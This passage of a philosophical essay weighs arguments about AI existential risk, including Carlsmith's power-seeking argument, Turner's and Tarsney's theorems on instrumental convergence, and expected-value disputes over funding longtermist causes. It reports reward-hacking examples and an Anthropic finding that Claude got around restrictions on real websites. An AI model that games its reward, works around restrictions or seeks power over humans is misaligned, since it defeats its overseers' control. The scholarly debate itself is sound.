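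These findings make a period of faster progress likely, but they do not prove there will be an intelligence explosion. They also weaken Thorstad's claim that it should be uncontroversial to call the singularity hypothesis false.

### Catastrophe without a singularity

AI does not have to become thousands of times more intelligent than us to be dangerous. Thorstad welcomes arguments for existential risk that don't rely on a singularity, but thinks they face extra difficulties. If AI improves slowly, rival systems have time to compete and people have time to react, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. If AI has ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion, proponents have to explain how these could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Thorstad points out that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail.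 And if the danger is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it.

The last hurdle is lower now than when Thorstad wrote, if METR is right about the pace. The others remain, but even an acceleration that stopped at ten times the old speed would fit a decade of progress into a year, leaving people much less time to react than his slow scenario allows. How fast AI improves is a separate question from how dangerous it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

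### Useful, pursued, catastrophic

Carlsmith's argument is the leading one that does not need a singularity. He holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act on goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals suit us, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
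4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concentrates on the third and fourth premises. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will find the same means useful and tend to pursue them. He separates this idea into three increasingly strong claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

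Most defences of instrumental convergence show only that power is useful. Carlsmith's conclusion also depends on the claim that AI systems would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, very few people want to rule the world, even though power is useful to them.

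One way to bridge the gap is to argue that AI will be badly misaligned. There are many small examples. An agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

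That exchange is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer when asked may still act differently when something gets in the way of its task.

### The theorem and Dreamland

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up. It can shut down, which is one state, or enter a room with three states and stay in any of them. If the four states have different rewards, the best state is in the room in three-quarters of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards, so in those cases the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice offers a copy of all the options of another, plus others, at least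 as many shufflings favour the choice with more options as favour the one with fewer. They conjecture that such agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He then replaces the shutdown state in the example with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the best state is in Dreamland in 97% of shufflings.

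If the theorem predicts what AI will do, we can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that all those states are much the same, then counting states doesn't predict its behaviour, including its behaviour around shutdown. Someone worried about AI should accept the second answer and say that an agent with goals in the outside world has reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about what the agent wants, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. Training also doesn't produce goals by shuffling them. Most shufflings of Thorstad's own values would have him rob old ladies instead of helping them across the road, but this doesn't tell us how likely he was to become a robber.

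### When power is worth the trouble

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals that maximises expected value according to those goals. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that if one option lets the agent bring about everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

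Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then we may not be able to predict an agent's choice from power alone. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule out one and leave the others equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others with a sixth each. If it likes every outcome but one, it will rule that one out. If it likes only one, it will raise that outcome's chance to a half, since ruling out another would raise it only to a third. Neither option simply gives the agent more power, so we have to know something about its goals to predict its choice.

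This problem mostly disappears if the agent can gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. The agent would then hold back only if seeking power had very large drawbacks or its prospects without it were already very good. Tarsney's result therefore makes the speed of AI progress matter again. Instrumental convergence predicts little where many systems and governments hold each other in check, but it could predict most about a single system far ahead of the rest. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so his result supports only part of Carlsmith's argument.

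In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. These incidents involve capable language models, so Thorstad cannot set them aside as he does the tomato-watering agent. They support the claim that getting past human controls is useful for many tasks, and give some support to the claim that AI will act on this. They do not support the claim that AI will go as far as disempowering humanity, but they are not much reassurance either, since Tarsney expects the incentive to seek power to be strongest for a system that could get nearly all of it, and Claude had no such opportunity.

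## Should small, weakly supported probabilities decide where money goes?

In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and counted this against giving extinction risk overwhelming importance. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that "probably false" is not enough, because a single credible model with enormous stakes makes the expected stakes high even if we think it 99% likely that little is at stake. He makes an exception for cases where an equally large and equally credible possibility points the other way.

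### A one per cent chance of safety

By Thorstad's figures, a 10% cut in this century's extinction risk is worth 0.1v on the Simple Model, where v is the value of one century, but 160v if the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries of peril. A 1% credence in the second scenario contributes 1.6v to the expected value, sixteen times the Simple Model's value. The table shows the total expected value when the rest of the credence goes to the Simple Model.

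| Credence in the time of perils | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 160v |
| 10% | 16.1v |
| 1% | 1.7v |
| 0.1% | 0.26v |
| 0.01% | 0.12v |

The time of perils contributes less than the Simple Model only if our credence in it is below about one in 1,600. Still, 1.7v is far from astronomical. With a 1% credence, spending a billion dollars has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million to match bed nets, compared with one in 200,000 on the Simple Model.

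Bentham's Bulldog reaches a much larger expected number of lives because he starts with a much larger future. He gives Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² happy lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10⁴⁸. Background risk and falling birth rates might each divide this by a hundred without making any practical difference. The credence in 10⁵² lives would have to be about 5 in 10⁴² for the expected number to fall to the Simple Model's 50 billion. A sceptic could say that the probability of a huge future falls as fast as its size grows. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can't be sure of this, and that even a small credence in a slower fall makes the expected number huge again.

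A reader of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that believers in a vast future are overconfident too, because they must think extinction almost impossible in each later century. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that the expected future can be infinite even if risk falls gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. That is correct, but the total grows extremely slowly. If the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on, the next billion years are worth only about 58 centuries like ours. A 10% cut in today's risk is then worth about 1.5 such centuries. Its value can be astronomical only if the risk falls much more steeply or later centuries are far more valuable than ours.

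### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad answered both writers in December 2025, in the "Epistemics" series on his blog. He accused them of the "nontrivial probability gambit", defending a disputed claim by giving it a small but significant probability without substantial new evidence.

His first objection is that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. Pascal's Wager is the argument that we should believe in God because the reward might be infinite, and the standard reply is that some other god might punish believers just as severely. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future spends their life tied up and listening to Christmas carols. If we gave that a 1% chance, preventing it would be a leading moral priority. He would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We can dismiss it by arguing that it is implausible, and he thinks the time of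 perils likewise needs an argument that it is plausible.

He also points out that the versions of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine four strong claims. Risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low without exception for a million years or more. If each claim has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8%. At 5% each, it is about six in a million. Pessimists already accept the first claim, so for them the other three matter most.

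Finally, each use of the gambit greatly reduces the expected value of longtermist projects. Thorstad calls his method of combining modest objections "shedding zeroes", since each objection removes a few orders of magnitude from that value. Suppose someone with the 160v estimate needs a second, independent 1% credence, perhaps in a contested theory of how to make decisions. The time of perils then contributes 0.016v, less than the Simple Model. Someone who starts with 10⁵² lives could apply about twenty such credences and still have a large expected value. So how strong this objection is depends on whether we take the largest population estimates seriously.

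The carols are a poor comparison, though, because nobody wants endless carols, whereas most people want to avoid dying in a catastrophe and many will work to prevent one. That gives us some reason to expect safety to improve, but not to expect a two-thousandfold improvement that lasts a million years.

### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who make extraordinary claims about the future, as he does with the singularity hypothesis. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low prior, so it is improbable before we consider the evidence for it.

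Chappell objects that people disagree about which claims are extraordinary. He finds it incredible that anyone could be nearly certain that humanity won't settle other stars within two thousand years. He thinks neither side can treat its own prior as the default, and whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer an argument. He adds that Thorstad's conclusion requires a vanishingly small credence in the scenario most favourable to longtermists, which is also a strong claim. Chappell says he used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, and that Thorstad misread it as an argument for that number. He accepts that some claims deserve negligible credence, such as a stranger's promise of astronomical rewards for the contents of your wallet.

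In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad explained that he doesn't publish his own credence because his papers don't give adequate grounds for a number, and referees would rightly make him remove it. When he calls the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive", he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly the arguments fare. He added that academic readers don't need to be reminded how uncertainty works, and that most of them doubt many of the claims he criticises even more than he does.

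This is a sensible rule for a journal article, but it leaves the case against funding incomplete. Credences of one in 500 and 10⁻¹⁵ are both compatible with "inconclusive", yet the first makes reducing risk about four times as valuable as it is on the Simple Model, and the second makes no difference. A donor has to act as if some number were right. Chappell's argument is also incomplete, because it shows what follows from a 1% credence but gives little reason to have one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. That counts against 10⁻¹⁵, but is little help in choosing between 1% and 0.01%.

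The same dispute arises about superintelligence. The Forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* asserts that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of it within five years. A critic replied that such an invention is unlikely in any particular decade, and that there was little or no evidence to outweigh this. In an exchange collected in *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, David Mathers sided with the 1% estimate but admitted that he couldn't prove it to a sceptic. He still doubted that the burden of proof was on his side, because serious people are trying to build the technology. The evidence has moved in his favour, since AI has improved quickly and now helps with AI research. There is no comparable evidence that civilisation will stay safe for a million years, so a donor can reasonably accept a 1% chance of superintelligence soon without accepting a 1% chance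 of lasting safety.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to resist long shots is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this, and Monton sets his own threshold at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The mathematicians Condorcet and Borel had earlier suggested much higher thresholds, roughly one in 100,000 and one in a million respectively.

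Monton's threshold is too low to rule out AI safety spending by itself. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a one in 100,000 chance that a well-spent billion dollars would avert an AI catastrophe. They note that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets against one-in-a-million dangers. Thorstad responds that the most valuable outcomes also depend on other doubtful claims. If we multiply their figure by 1% for the time of perils and 1% for an enormous population, the result is one in a billion, which is below Borel's threshold but far above Monton's. A few more doubtful claims would bring it below Monton's too. The probability also depends on what we count as one decision, since a $5,000 share of that billion has about a one in 20 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, even before the other doubts are included.

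Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe the main problem with ignoring tiny probabilities in "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values". Suppose you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten in exchange for a 0.1% reduction in your chance of getting it. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after 50,000 trades, your chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹. Anyone who ignores chances that small must refuse one of the trades, even though it would barely reduce their chance of winning, and however large the prize. The alternatives are to accept every trade, or to deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. All three options are hard to accept. Thorstad has some sympathy with accepting the trades, so his case doesn't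 depend on setting a threshold below which probabilities can be ignored.

### Counting only people alive today

Donors can avoid most of this argument by leaving future generations out of the calculation. If extinction would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $4 billion, that is $5,000 per life, about what a very good health charity spends to save one.

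Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the best-developed argument of this kind. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They think this would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They don't have space to defend that figure fully, so they ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

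On these assumptions the programme saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, at about $2.2 million each. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses safety measures, so the programme is good value by the government's usual standard. It still meets that standard after Shulman and Thornley discount the benefits by 7% a year and count only Americans alive today.

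The programme faces a much harder test when a donor is choosing between charities. Counting everyone in the world, it saves five million lives at $80,000 each. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the cost per life falls to $16,000, still about three times that of bed nets. The Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* similarly finds, from a rough comparison, that work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as near-term causes if future people don't count, so a strong preference for it may depend on counting them.

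AI safety could do better than the programme as a whole, since Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for it. To match $5,000 per life, that money would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe with five billion deaths by 0.04 percentage points. Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century implies a risk of about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about a twenty-fifth of the risk for one decade. That sounds achievable, but Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. On Greaves and MacAskill's less favourable lower bound, a billion dollars buys a one in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people, which comes to $12,500 per life.

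Leaving out future people avoids Thorstad's objections about cumulative risk, the time of perils and future population. Background risk hardly matters either, because most people alive today will be dead within a century. His doubts about whether AI will seize power, and whether money can do much to prevent it, still apply in full. They are also more damaging here, because the estimated benefit is much smaller without future people, so a smaller reduction can reverse the conclusion. To save lives at $5,000 each, a billion dollars has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. That is one part in 4,000 of the risk from AI in our lifetimes if the risk is 10%, but a quarter of it if the risk is 0.01%. A donor who shares Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking could easily believe the second figure and prefer bed nets, without holding any view about the far future.

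### How soon?

The case from present lives also requires the danger to arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive. Thorstad argued in 2024 that the case for acting now weakens as the threat becomes more distant. Safety work on today's systems might be useless for later ones, just as methods for the logic-based programs of earlier decades may be of little use for modern neural networks. Later generations might also be richer and better informed, with fewer people in extreme poverty to help.

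Forecasts from 2026 weaken this argument. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, by which he means AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

Hassabis's company is trying to build AGI, but others expect it much later. An expert panel surveyed in April and May gave a median date of 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to beat the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person.

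Track records favour the earlier dates, at least for the short term. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same correction applied to Hassabis, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. But a pattern from 18 months may not hold for a much larger and vaguer milestone.

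Even 2050 is within the lifetime of most people now alive, so leaving the problem to a later generation is no longer a good option. Near dates also make it more likely that today's safety research will apply to the systems that matter, though they leave less time for slow research to produce results. They don't show that those systems will seek power over us. Thorstad's argument about distance in time is now much weaker, but his other doubts about AI risk don't depend on it.

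### Politics and the distant future

Amia Srinivasan raised a different objection before AI became the movement's largest concern. In "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" (2015), her London Review of Books review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, she complains that effective altruists ask what one person can add at the margin and leave aside the political and economic systems that keep people poor. She asks what the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be. To answer, we would have to put a probability and a value on an unrecognisably different world.

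The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied that a person can decide only what she herself will do, not what her community or state will do. That is true, but it doesn't tell her whether to give to a charity or join a political movement. Effective altruists can also reply that they favour political change whenever it does the most good. But Srinivasan's question is now harder for them to set aside, because they estimate probabilities for a world transformed by AI, which is as unfamiliar as one transformed by revolution. If a 1% credence in an enormous benefit justifies AI safety work, someone could claim that it also justifies working for a revolution. Anyone who rejects the claim about revolution has to compare the evidence for the two, as Thorstad demands.

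In "The Washout Argument Against Longtermism", Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we have no good reason to think any action open to us will have a non-negligible good effect a billion years from now. One reason is that small chances of failure compound. If there is a 1% chance each century that something will wipe out the benefit of what we do, the benefit has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of lasting a million. He also thinks we can't tell whether effects a billion years away will be good or bad. In his view, we can't even say whether human extinction would be more likely to do harm than good on that timescale.

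Chappell replies that the first argument relies on a single constant probability, when we should also give some credence to models in which the chance of failure falls. Extinction is a good candidate for a lasting effect, because an extinct species does not come back. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* responds to cluelessness by pointing out that we would be surprised if a global nuclear war turned out to be good for humanity in the long run. Few people think that expecting a good outcome is more credible than expecting a bad one, so even a modest credence that we can predict the direction of the war's effect is enough to favour preventing it.

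A commenter on the post objected that this works only if we can give each option a precise expected value. If we can give only a wide range, from very bad to very good, a small reason in favour of one option shifts its range slightly but leaves the two ranges overlapping, so neither option comes out better. This is a serious problem for claims about the next billion years, but much less of one for someone who wants to stop AI from killing people alive today, because that person doesn't need to predict so far ahead.
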